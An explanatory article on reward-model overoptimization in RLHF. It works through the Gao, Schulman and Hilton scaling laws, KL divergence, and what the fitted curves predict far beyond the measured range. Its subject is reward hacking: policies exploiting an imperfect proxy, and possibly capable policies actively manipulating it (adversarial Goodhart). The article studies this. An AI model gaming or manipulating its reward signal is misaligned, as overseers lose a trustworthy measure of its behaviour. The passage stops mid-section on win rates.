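# Extrapolating fitted gold-reward curves far beyond the measured range of KL divergence

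## The measured curves and how far the measurements reach

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Annotators compare pairs of responses and mark the one they prefer. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices by scoring each response, then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. In this literature the language model is called the *policy*, meaning a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt. The *initial policy* is the model before this optimization.

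A reward model only approximates what people want. It learns from a limited number of comparisons, and annotators typically agree with one another only 60 to 75 percent of the time, according to figures cited in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023). It can also be badly wrong about responses unlike any in its training data. A little optimization against such a model usually improves the answers. With more, the policy shifts toward responses that the reward model overrates, and quality drops while the score keeps rising. Researchers call this overoptimization and treat it as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

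In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the rise and fall of gold reward at OpenAI and fitted a short formula to the curve for each of two optimization methods. These formulas can be evaluated at any amount of optimization, even a thousand times the largest amount measured. Whether the results mean anything that far outside the measured range depends partly on what the experiments covered.

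### KL divergence, the horizontal axis

Researchers usually measure the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimized policy and the initial one. For a response drawn from the optimized policy, take the ratio of its probability under that policy to its probability under the initial policy. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over many such responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the optimized policy puts more weight on responses that the initial policy rarely gave. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

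If a policy answers a question "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, and training raises "yes" to 90 percent, the KL divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or 0.37 nats. If it always answers "yes", the KL is log 2, or 0.69 nats, the maximum for this question. Real responses contain many tokens (words or pieces of words), and their contributions add up, so a shift of 0.37 nats at each of a hundred tokens makes 37 nats for the whole response.

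OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives another way to picture KL divergence. If someone samples from the initial policy until a response falls in a chosen subset, and keeps that response, the KL divergence from the initial policy is the negative logarithm of the subset's probability. So 6.9 nats corresponds to a subset with a probability of about one in 1,000, and 10 nats to about one in 22,000. Practitioners watch KL divergence closely during training, partly because a very large value can point to a bug or a broken model, as Nathan Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

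For small changes in a policy, KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. Raising the probability of "yes" from 50 to 55 percent gives a KL divergence of 0.005 nats, and raising it from 50 to 60 percent gives 0.020, four times as much for twice the shift. For this reason, Gao and colleagues write their formulas in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence.

### The experiment

Measuring true quality against KL takes many human labels, because the effects are small and every point on the curve is a separate measurement. Gao and colleagues avoided this with a synthetic set-up in which a fixed 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's earlier InstructGPT work replaced the human judges. Its score is the *gold reward*, which the experiment defines as true quality.

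The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, each pair answering the same prompt, and always marked the response with the higher gold score as preferred. The team held back a tenth of these comparisons for testing and used the other 90,000 to train *proxy* reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They dropped two smaller proxies that did barely better than chance. The policies were GPT-3 models, most with 1.2 billion parameters, that had already had some supervised training on human-written demonstrations.

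They then optimized the policy against the proxy alone, using two methods, and scored the results with both models. One method was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the policy's weights in many small steps. RLHF normally subtracts a KL divergence penalty from the reward to keep the policy near its starting point, but the team set this penalty to zero except in one set of runs that tested its effect. The other method, best-of-n sampling, leaves the weights unchanged. It draws n responses from the initial policy and returns the one with the highest proxy reward.

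"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" includes sample answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among n = 10 samples, the answer with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100 it was a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000 it was a definition of a pothole, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55. Gold scores for single prompts jump around like this, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

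Reward scores have no natural zero, so the team shifted each model's scores to give the initial policy an average of 0. They also rescaled the gold scores to unit variance. A gold reward of 0.5 therefore means that the optimized policy's responses score, on average, half a standard deviation above the initial policy's. A negative value means that optimization made the policy worse.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, leogao's forum post announcing the work, lists three gaps in real RLHF: the reward model is less valid on unfamiliar responses, it fits its data imperfectly, and the data do not fully reflect human intent. The experiment leaves out the third, which the post calls plausibly the larger part of the difficulty. The conference version of the paper (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) adds that the synthetic method can give only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that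 the underestimate probably worsens as the proxy approaches the gold model in size.

### The two fitted forms

Gold reward rose at first and later fell under both methods, but the shapes differed enough to need different formulas. For best-of-n Gao and colleagues settled on the quadratic form

R(d) = d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning on the logarithmic form

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

R is the gold reward, and α and β are constants that the team fitted separately for each method and set-up. Dividing R by d gives the average gain per unit of distance. In best-of-n, this gain starts at α and falls by β for each further unit of d. In reinforcement learning, it falls by β each time log d grows by one, so each further drop of β requires multiplying d by the same factor. Both curves peak and then, at a larger KL, return to zero, the starting level of gold reward.

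In the quadratic form, α is the slope of the curve at the origin. The logarithmic form has no finite slope there, because −log d grows without limit as d shrinks. Its α is instead the gold reward at 1 nat, where log d is zero. Gao and colleagues say that the logarithmic form probably fails near the origin, and that they kept it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

Gao and colleagues also interpret the constants, using a taxonomy of Goodhart effects by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. They link α to the *regressional* kind. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting responses with a high proxy score then selects for gold reward and noise in proportion to their variances. If the variances are equal, half of every proxy gain is a gain in gold reward. This makes the gold reward rise more slowly than the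 proxy, but it can never make it fall. They attribute the decline mostly to *extremal* Goodhart, which they identify with β. As optimization moves the responses out of the range on which the proxy was trained, the link between proxy and gold weakens. Their example is answer length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length far past the point where it helps.

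A reader of the forum post objected that Goodhart effects need not separate so neatly into terms of a formula. leogao partly agreed, saying that simple noise can be separated cleanly but the rest is "a bit blurry". The labels linking terms to Goodhart effects are best taken as an interpretation of the fit, which does not depend on them.

In reinforcement learning, a single α fit every proxy size, so the curves for a 3-million-parameter proxy and a 3-billion-parameter one differ only in β, which shrinks smoothly as the proxy grows. Lambert writes in lecture slides that larger proxies "turn over later and more gently". The amount of training data also mattered, though Gao and colleagues found no equally clean rule for it. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from the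 optimization than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL.

Other groups have since found the same general shape. Coste and colleagues reproduced it qualitatively with open models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) fitted the logarithmic form to methods that train no separate reward model, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold scores. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and still summarizes the 2022 finding as a rise like the square root of KL, then a decline past some budget.

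### How far the best-of-n data go

For best-of-n the KL divergence follows from n alone. Rank every response by the fraction of the initial policy's responses that score below it on the proxy. A single draw has a rank u spread evenly between 0 and 1, with density 1. The best of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which piles up near 1. The KL divergence is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) under that second density, or log n + (n − 1) times the average of log u. For the largest of n draws the average of log u is −1/n, and so

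KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Past the first few draws this is close to log n − 1.

| n | KL (nats) | d |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 |
| 12,500 | 8.4 | 2.9 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 |

Gao and colleagues chose the quadratic form after seeing data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment out to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new points well. They call this a true advance prediction, which is fair, and it is the best evidence in the paper that either form extrapolates at all. But going from 6 to 10 nats multiplies KL by only 1.7 and d, the variable the formula uses, by only 1.3. Going to ten times the measured KL would multiply d by 3.2, and going to a thousand times would multiply it by 32.

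Even the 10 nats is strictly an upper bound, because the derivation assumes that the n draws are all different. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula never understates the true KL and can overstate it without limit. Its example is a model with two equally likely outputs, like the yes-or-no policy above, whose true KL never exceeds 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 5.9 at n = 1,000. The paper also shows that the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the initial policy's most likely response. At n = 60,000, δ is multiplied by about 7 billion, so this guarantee is useful only if no response has a probability above roughly one in a hundred billion. Prompts with long free-form answers should easily meet this condition, but prompts with a natural two-word answer, like the sponge riddle, would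 not, and on those the policy had probably moved less than 10 nats.

Nobody is likely to extend the best-of-n curve much further by drawing more samples, because n grows exponentially with KL. Coste and colleagues stopped at 12,500 samples per prompt, and generating and scoring the answers to 1,000 prompts took about 700 GPU-hours. Reaching 20 nats takes about 1.3 billion samples per prompt, which would need about 74 million GPU-hours for the same prompts if compute scales with the number of samples.

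### How far the reinforcement learning data go

The reinforcement learning runs went further in KL than best-of-n, but in their text Gao and colleagues give an upper limit in nats only for best-of-n. For reinforcement learning, they report only that it "consumes" far more KL for the same amount of optimization. OpenAI reports that in settings such as summarization its reinforcement learning runs typically reached around 10 nats before the true objective started to fall. In the replication by Coste and colleagues, which trained for 3,000 PPO steps, most runs stayed below a KL of 150, and the plots cut off the few that went beyond. They used different models and their own KL estimate, so that figure is only roughly comparable. For reinforcement learning, it seems reasonable to assume that gold reward peaks somewhere in the tens of nats or below and that the measurements extend to perhaps a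 hundred or so.

The test of the logarithmic form was weaker too. In the conference version, Gao and colleagues explain that they chose this form after looking at the entire data set. They then refitted α and β on the low-KL part and checked the curve against the rest. This check shows that the parameters are stable, but it cannot show that someone who had seen only the low-KL part would have chosen the logarithmic form over the alternatives.

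The team also fitted the same two forms to the proxy scores, but when extrapolated to higher KL, the fits were systematically too low for both methods. The proxy score seems to eventually grow roughly linearly with d, but a linear fit did not match the best-of-n data well either. The team left the question open. This suggests that a good fit at low KL may not hold at higher KL, although the failure concerns the proxy curve, and the gold fits held up better.

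Reinforcement learning can leave the measured range more easily than best-of-n. Each step starts from the policy that the previous step produced, and Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grows about linearly. If that trend continued, a thousandfold increase in KL would need only about 32 times as many steps, and a training run can plausibly be that much longer. PPO already slows the drift, because its objective limits how far the policy moves in any one update. With a strong enough explicit penalty, KL levels off.

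Runs with different penalties followed the same curve of gold reward against KL but stopped at different points, as if training had ended early. Gao and colleagues trust this result less than their others because they saw signs that it depends on the training settings. They also insist that KL cannot be used to compare methods. A policy can change in ways that increase KL without affecting either reward, and a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour a great deal. A KL value in the far range of one method's curve therefore does not correspond to a fixed KL value on the other's. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike.

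The linear growth of d led them to one extrapolation of their own. Developers often collect fresh comparisons and retrain the reward model partway through. If d simply adds up across k such rounds and the constants stay the same, each round covers a distance d/k and earns (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)). The total is

R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Retraining adds βd log k to the final gold reward by keeping every round on the early part of the curve. A policy could then move very far from its starting point without any single reward model being optimized against beyond a modest KL. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail once the rounds get short enough, because the logarithmic form is wrong near the origin.

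### What the authors say about the limit

The 2022 version of the paper contains two remarks about optimization beyond the measured range. In one, in the discussion of extremal Goodhart, Gao and colleagues write that the β term "in the limit of optimization, results in an unbounded loss of utility". This is true of the formulas, since both expressions decrease without bound as d increases when β is positive. Gao and colleagues support the claim by comparison with a theoretical model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, in which a proxy that leaves out relevant features leads, under certain conditions, to unbounded loss. They offer no measurement of unbounded loss, and could not have, because their best-of-n data end at 10 nats.

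The other remark points the opposite way. A capable enough policy might actively manipulate the proxy, which the taxonomy calls *adversarial* Goodhart. The authors judged the GPT-3 policies in the experiment too weak to do this, but thought it entirely plausible that later systems could. The scaling laws might then break down, so the authors "advise caution when using these results for extrapolation". This caution is about more capable policies and does not directly address a weak policy at very high KL.

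Neither passage is in the 2023 conference version. Its suggestions for future work still include a milder remark that adversarial Goodhart may come with phase changes that break the trends.

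## What the formulas predict at ten, a hundred and a thousand times the peak KL

Both fitted forms fall without limit as KL grows, and they predict specific gold rewards at any given KL, such as 250 or 2,500 nats. The position and height of the peak determine the two constants in each formula, so anyone who knows the peak can calculate the rest of the curve.

### Where the curves peak and where they return to zero

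The logarithmic form is R = αd − βd log d. Its slope is α − β − β log d, which reaches zero when log d = α/β − 1. The peak is therefore at

d* = exp(α/β − 1).

At that point α − β log d* equals β, so the height of the peak is βd*. Gold reward returns to the initial policy's level when α − β log d reaches zero, at d = exp(α/β), which is e ≈ 2.72 times d*. Since KL is the square of d, any run that follows the logarithmic form has lost all of its gains by e² ≈ 7.4 times the peak KL, whatever the values of α and β.

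The quadratic form is simpler. Its slope is α − 2βd, which puts the peak at d* = α/2β with a height of α²/4β. The zero crossing is at α/β, twice as far out in d and four times as far in KL. (Both versions of the paper by Gao and colleagues have a caption that gives α/2β as the predicted maximum gold score for best-of-n. That is the position of the peak. The maximum score is α²/4β.)

### The same curves in units of the peak

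Let x = d/d*, the distance from the initial policy as a multiple of the distance at the peak. In the logarithmic form α = β(1 + log d*), so R = βd* · x(1 − log x). In the quadratic form α = 2βd*, so R = β(d*)² · x(2 − x). In both cases the factor in front is the height of the peak. Dividing by that height reduces every logarithmic fit to x(1 − log x) and every quadratic fit to x(2 − x), regardless of the reward model or its training data.

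The table evaluates both. The last column shows the pure square-root law, R = α√K, which has no peak. It is scaled to equal 1 at the same KL, so its value is x.

| KL, as a multiple of the peak KL | x | Logarithmic form | Quadratic form | Pure square-root law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.61 | 0 | 2 |
| 7.4 | 2.7 | 0 | −2.0 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 3.2 | −0.48 | −3.7 | 3.2 |
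| 100 | 10 | −13 | −80 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 32 | −78 | −937 | 32 |

The two fitted forms are close near the peak. Doubling the KL from its peak value reduces the gain by 8 percent under the logarithmic form and 17 percent under the quadratic form. At ten times the peak KL, the logarithmic form predicts a gold reward below the policy's starting point by about half the peak gain, and the quadratic form predicts a shortfall nearly eight times as large. At a thousand times, the quadratic form's shortfall is twelve times as large.

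Each column is relative to its own peak, so a row represents a different number of nats in each. The logarithmic column is the prediction for reinforcement learning, and the quadratic column is the prediction for best-of-n. Both columns are candidate predictions for methods that train on preferences directly, because *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that a quadratic in d fits their win rates about as well as the logarithmic form does.

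### The square-root column

The pure square-root law comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), where plots of reward against √KL during training were close to straight lines. The paper's explanation is that KL grows with the square of a small change in the policy, while reward should grow in direct proportion to the change, because the initial policy has not been optimized for reward and there is no reason to expect it to be at a maximum. Reward should then grow in proportion to √KL.

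This argument covers only small changes. Bai and colleagues took the straight lines as a sign that most of their training stayed in that regime, with KL typically below 100 nats. They also suggest that the line might be an upper bound on reward at any given KL, but call this one of their bolder guesses. Their plots show the score of a learned reward model, which is closer to proxy reward than to gold reward. Proxy scores also grew roughly linearly with d in the 2022 experiments, so a developer who logs only proxy reward would see something like the last column of the table, while gold reward followed one of the other two.

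In a simplified model, Aouad and colleagues prove a version of the upper bound. Every possible response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation σ, and the policy can learn about these rewards only from M pairwise comparisons. The average gain over the initial policy can then never exceed

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all responses that count as possible answers to a given prompt. The bound grows like √K until K reaches log(1 + 2pM), and then stays flat. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and because the rewards are independent, the comparisons carry no information about any others. Once the policy reliably picks the best response it has evidence for, further KL buys nothing.

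With p = 1, the most generous value, and the 90,000 training comparisons that Gao and colleagues used, the bound stops growing at about 12 nats and 4.9σ. A hundred times more comparisons would raise it only to 5.8σ. Real reward models generalize to responses they have never seen, which this model mostly rules out, so 12 nats is not a forecast for an actual system. Still, the square-root law could continue for three more orders of magnitude of KL only with a steady supply of new preference data. Aouad and colleagues also ran an experiment that varied M from 600 to 300,000, and the best gold reward closely followed √log M. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well (R² of 0.990, against 0.992 for √log M). They drew at most 8,192 samples per prompt, a KL of about 8 nats, so the experiment supports the slow growth with data but cannot test the square-root law at much larger KL.

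### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from any fit. Suppose a reinforcement learning run peaks at 25 nats, where its gold reward is one standard deviation above the initial policy's. Then d* = 5, and since the height βd* is 1, β = 0.2. From α = β(1 + log d*), α is about 0.52. The logarithmic form now predicts:

- a return to the starting level at 185 nats;
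- a gold reward of −0.48 at 250 nats, and −1 at about 320 nats;
- −13 at 2,500 nats and −78 at 25,000 nats.

The position of the peak is very sensitive to the constants because α/β is inside an exponential. If α stays at 0.52 and β drops from 0.20 to 0.15, the peak moves from 25 to 142 nats and rises from 1 to 1.8, the zero crossing moves from 185 to about 1,050 nats, and the predicted gold reward at 2,500 nats changes from −13 to −3.2. Under the formula, larger proxies would help in this way, since they lower β and leave α unchanged. If β is 0.22 instead, the peak is at 16 nats and the zero crossing at 115, so a 10 percent error in β, with α held fixed, is enough to misplace the zero crossing by more than a third.

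A gold reward of −13 is 13 standard deviations below the initial policy's average. If that policy's gold scores were normally distributed, about 6 in 10³⁹ of its responses would score that low or lower. The formula predicts that the optimized policy's average response would score that low.

A predicted score of −13 can also be expressed as the chance that a judge would prefer that policy to the initial one. Reward models of this type convert a difference in scores into a probability of preference: if response A scores D points lower than response B, the chance that a judge prefers A is 1/(1 + exp(D)). A one-point deficit gives 27 percent, and a 13-point deficit gives about one in 440,000. Because the gold scores are rescaled, one standard deviation need not equal one point on this scale. If it equaled half a point, the chance would be about one in 670. Under either conversion, a judge would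 pick the initial policy almost every time. The same is true at −78, and no practical number of comparisons with the initial policy could distinguish a policy at −78 from one at −13. Whether a gold reward model can output such scores at all depends on its range.

### How fast the curves fall in the end

Since d = √K and log d = ½ log K, the two forms can also be written in terms of KL:

- logarithmic: R = α√K − (β/2)√K log K
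- quadratic: R = α√K − βK

For very large K, the second term dominates in both formulas. The logarithmic form then falls like −(β/2)√K log K, slightly faster than the square root of KL, and the quadratic form falls like −βK, in proportion to KL. In the quadratic form, β equals the peak height divided by the peak KL, so far beyond the peak, gold reward drops by about one peak height each time KL increases by an amount equal to the peak KL.

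These limiting rates are inaccurate at realistic distances, at least for the logarithmic form. In the worked example, the leading term alone gives −39 at 2,500 nats and −160 at 25,000 nats, while the full formula gives −13 and −78. The α term stays above a tenth of the β term until K reaches about 5 × 10²² nats. In the quadratic form, it falls below a tenth at 400 times the peak KL.

When plotted against KL, the logarithmic curve bends after its zero crossing and looks as if it were settling toward a floor, although the formula has none. Its slope per nat is −β log x/(2d), so it falls fastest at x = e, which is the zero crossing. In the example, gold reward at that point falls by one standard deviation every 136 nats. At a KL of 2,500 nats the same loss takes about 220 nats, and at 25,000 nats about 460. The quadratic curve doesn't seem to level off in this way, because its slope per nat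 keeps getting steeper as it approaches −β.

### From KL to training steps

When reinforcement learning has no KL penalty, d grows about linearly with training steps, so the x column of the table also gives the approximate number of steps as a multiple of the number at the peak. Training for ten times as many steps therefore produces about a hundred times the KL.

On this reading, training can soon reach the far range, the part of a fitted curve beyond the measured KL values. If gold reward peaks after 1,000 steps and KL keeps growing in the same way, the logarithmic form predicts that gold reward returns to its starting level after about 2,700 steps. After 10,000 steps, it predicts a gold reward below the starting level by 13 times the height of the peak.

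Best-of-n cannot reach nearly as high a KL, because n grows exponentially with KL. If the peak is at 6 nats, to take another illustrative value, the zero crossing at 24 nats would need 72 billion samples per prompt, and ten times the peak KL would need 3 × 10²⁶. Anyone who optimizes by sampling therefore cannot reach the negative part of the quadratic column unless the peak comes at a much lower KL.

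### Repeated rounds with fresh reward models

So far the policy has been optimized against one fixed reward model. Under the assumptions of Gao and colleagues, k rounds with fresh reward models add βd log k to the final gold reward. This replaces α with α + β log k, so the new curve is R_k(d) = k · R(d/k), the single-round curve enlarged k times in both directions. The peak's height, its location d* and the zero crossing are all multiplied by k. In KL, the peak and the zero crossing move out by a factor of k².

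In the worked example, using four rounds instead of one moves the peak from 25 to 400 nats, raises the peak gold reward from 1 to 4, and moves the zero crossing from 185 to about 2,960 nats. At 2,500 nats, the formula predicts a gold reward of −13 for one round and +0.8 for four. At 25,000 nats, it predicts −34 for four rounds, which is better than the −78 for one round but still a collapse. For any fixed number of rounds, the β term eventually dominates, and gold reward falls at the same limiting rate as before.

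For gold reward not to fall at all, the number of rounds, k, has to grow in proportion to d. If every round stops exactly at its peak, k equals d/d* and the total gold reward is βd, or β√K. This is the pure square-root law again, but now there is a reason to expect it to continue, because the policy keeps receiving new preference data. In the example, 2,500 nats would take ten rounds and 25,000 nats about 32.

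At a fixed distance, the formula's gold reward keeps increasing with log k, so cutting the same path into ever shorter rounds appears to produce unlimited gains, which is implausible. The predicted gain in the example at 1 nat is 0.52 with one round and 1.9 with a thousand. If gold rewards are normally distributed, the bound σ√(2K) from Aouad and colleagues limits the gain at 1 nat to 1.41, which the formula exceeds after about 87 rounds. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail in this way when rounds are short.

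It is also a strong assumption that distances add up, which holds if each round pushes the policy further in the same direction. KL behaves like a squared distance for small changes, so if each round moved the policy at right angles to the earlier ones, the KL values would add, not their square roots. Ten rounds of 25 nats would then total 250 nats instead of the 2,500 that the formula gives. A commenter on the forum post by Gao and colleagues pointed out that KL is only locally a distance. leogao replied that it did not need to be one, which is fair when KL is used as a horizontal axis but not when adding up rounds.

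Experimental evidence suggests that α and β are not constant. Bai and colleagues, who proposed this kind of repeated training, tested their final reward model on comparisons from three sources. It matched the human choice 74 percent of the time on responses from the basic models, 70 percent on responses selected by best-of-n, and 67 percent on responses from models already trained by reinforcement learning. Better responses are harder to tell apart, so the comparisons are probably harder for a reward model in a late round than for one in the first. Even so, when Bai and colleagues trained two policies on equally large datasets, crowdworkers preferred the one whose data included responses from the later models.

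Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the more direct test in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, training a small policy for four rounds of 6,000 PPO steps each. In every round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled new responses to 1,000 instructions, and they trained a new 70-million-parameter proxy. In the best-performing version, each round restarted from the initial policy, and the proxy learned from all the comparisons collected so far. First-round policies fell to negative gold scores beyond about 200 nats, while fourth-round policies stayed positive at high KL. But the gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

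That version differs from the scenario in the formula because the policy returns to the start each round, so distance never accumulates. The proxy improves from round to round, which corresponds to a smaller β in the formula. Gao and colleagues had assumed that β was constant.

In another version, each round continued from the previous round's policy, as the formula assumes. The policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold reward did not get above zero in the third or fourth. If the formula were right, a fresh proxy would have put the policy back on the steep early part of the curve, and gold reward would have risen at the start of each round even if the previous round had gone too far. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to the policy's falling entropy after so much training, which made its outputs less varied and left later rounds little to learn from. Starting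 each round from a blend of earlier policies' weights gave steady improvement but did not catch up with restarting from the initial policy. The blend did better with 160-million-parameter proxies, and Wolf and colleagues suggest that it might catch up after more rounds.

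## Why fits that agree inside the measured range disagree outside it

At 100 times the KL where gold reward peaks, the logarithmic form gives −13 times the peak reward and the quadratic form gives −80 times, although each fitted its own data well. A formula with two adjustable constants can follow a short stretch of almost any smooth curve. Beyond that stretch, its values depend on its shape, which the data may constrain very little. Gao and colleagues tried several shapes for reinforcement learning before choosing the logarithm, and the rejected ones show how much the extrapolated values depend on that choice.

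### The rejected forms

They looked for alternatives to the logarithmic form because its slope is infinite at the origin, whereas the small-change argument by Bai and colleagues predicts a finite one. In the worked example that peaks at 25 nats, the gain per unit of d is 0.52 at 1 nat, 0.98 at 0.01 nats and 1.44 at 0.0001 nats. If gold scores are normally distributed, no policy can gain more than √2 ≈ 1.41 standard deviations per unit of d, by the bound σ√(2K) from Aouad and colleagues. The formula therefore gives impossible values below about 0.00013 nats. This error makes no practical difference, because the whole gain at that point is only 0.016 standard deviations, but it means the formula already fails at one end of the curve.

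One repair is to add 1 inside the logarithm:

R = d(α − β log(1 + d)).

The slope at the origin is then α. Gao and colleagues found that this form extrapolated substantially worse, and dropped it. They give no reason, but a plausible one is that the form changes from nearly quadratic to nearly logarithmic around d = 1, since log(1 + d) is close to d when d is small and close to log d when d is large. Constants fitted on one side of the change may not suit the other. The 1 has no special meaning, and replacing it with a fitted constant would let the change happen elsewhere, but would add a third adjustable constant.

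Once the peak is known, this repair makes a modest difference. With a peak of one standard deviation at 25 nats, the repaired form returns to zero at 164 nats instead of 185. It gives −15.7 instead of −13 at 2,500 nats, and −93 instead of −78 at 25,000 nats. The poor extrapolation that Gao and colleagues saw probably came from fits to low-KL data that misplaced the peak, since the curve beyond the peak scales with it.

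Their other repair replaces the logarithm with a power of d:

R = d(α − βd^γ).

The slope at the origin is again α. The best fits had small values of γ, and a small γ turns the power law back into the logarithmic form. To see this, write α = a + b/γ and β = b/γ. The formula becomes

R = d(a − b · (d^γ − 1)/γ),

and (d^γ − 1)/γ approaches log d as γ shrinks. At d = 5, where log d is 1.61, the expression equals 1.75 for γ = 0.1 and 1.62 for γ = 0.01. Gao and colleagues kept the logarithm, which does nearly the same job with one constant fewer.

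### One family that contains both published forms

The power law is also a convenient way to compare the published forms, because both belong to it. Setting γ = 1 gives the quadratic form, and letting γ go to 0 gives the logarithmic one. The slope of the power law is α − β(1 + γ)d^γ, so the peak lies where d^γ = α/(β(1 + γ)). Measuring distance in units of the peak distance (x = d/d*) and reward in units of the peak height leaves a formula with only γ in it:

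x((1 + γ) − x^γ)/γ.

The curve is x(2 − x) at γ = 1 and approaches x(1 − log x) as γ goes to 0, which are the two expressions from the earlier table. It returns to zero at x = (1 + γ)^(1/γ). The KL at that point is 4 times the KL at the peak for γ = 1, 5.1 times for γ = 0.5, 6.7 times for γ = 0.1, and 7.4 times in the logarithmic limit.

| KL, as a multiple of the peak KL | γ → 0 (logarithmic) | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 (quadratic) |
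|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0 |
| 10 | −0.48 | −0.70 | −1.8 | −3.7 |
| 100 | −13 | −16 | −33 | −80 |
| 1,000 | −78 | −99 | −261 | −937 |

Between half and twice the peak KL, all four curves lie within a tenth of the peak height of one another. At a hundred times the peak KL, the lowest curve is six times as far below zero as the highest.

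Every smooth curve looks like a parabola near its peak, so measurements there can establish the peak's position, its height and how sharply the curve bends. In this family, the curvature at the peak is 1 + γ in these units. A quadratic curve bends twice as sharply as a logarithmic one with the same peak, a difference that careful measurements might detect. Neighbouring exponents are much harder to separate. The curves for γ → 0 and γ = 0.1 differ by less than 0.01 of the peak height at twice the peak KL, and by 0.05 at four times. Separating them is even harder in a real fit, which can also shift the peak's position and height to follow the data.

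The small exponents that Gao and colleagues found do provide some information about reinforcement learning. If γ lies between 0 and 0.1, the family gives between −13 and −16 at a hundred times the peak KL, which is a fairly narrow range. But that range holds only within the family, and every member with a positive or zero exponent falls without limit by construction. Negative exponents give gentler curves. With γ = −0.5, the formula becomes 2√x − x, which is still 0.96 at twice the peak KL, reaches zero at sixteen times, and gives −3.7 at a hundred times.

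The true curve also doesn't have to belong to any such family. Gold reward could follow the logarithmic form exactly up to the zero crossing and then level off at −2. Data that end at the zero crossing would fit this curve and the logarithmic form equally well.

### What the advance prediction could rule out

The advance prediction for best-of-n extended from 6 nats to 10, a factor of only 1.3 in d. If a curve peaks at 6 nats, its height at 10 nats is 0.92 of the peak under the quadratic form, 0.94 under the form with γ = 0.5, and 0.96 under the logarithmic form. For the test to tell these forms apart, the measurement would have to be accurate to a few hundredths of the peak height.

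The test is stricter when the peak comes earlier. If the peak is at 2 nats, the quadratic form gives 0.46 at 6 nats and −0.53 at 10, while a logarithmic form with the same peak gives 0.78 and 0.44. Gold reward peaks at a lower KL when the proxy is smaller, so the curves for small proxies were a stricter test of the formula than those for large ones. The prediction is good evidence for the quadratic form over the range it covered, but much weaker evidence at 60 or 600 nats.

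### A fit that failed on the same experiment

Extrapolation did fail for the proxy scores in the same experiment, where the fitted curves ran too low at higher KL.

The quadratic form must eventually fail for best-of-n proxy scores. Fits to proxy scores gave much lower values of β than fits to gold scores, but any positive β puts a peak at d = α/(2β) and a decline after it. The average proxy score of best-of-n can never decline as n grows, because another draw can only raise the highest score in the sample or leave it unchanged. The formula must therefore fall below the true curve at some distance, even if it fits perfectly at the start. Gao and colleagues also saw the proxy scores bend at low KL before growing roughly linearly, and a formula that continues the early bend runs below such a curve.

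Gold reward can decline, so the same argument does not apply to it. But extrapolating a fit to the first part of the decline still means assuming that the decline will keep steepening, or easing, as the formula predicts. That kind of assumption was wrong for the proxy scores in the same set of runs.

### Win rates

In 2024, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* applied the logarithmic form to the win rate, which can only lie between 0 and 1. The team used three direct alignment methods, which need no separate reward model, to train Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They trained with seven strengths of KL penalty for each method. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries of held-out posts with summaries written by people, and the win rate is the share of these comparisons that the model won.

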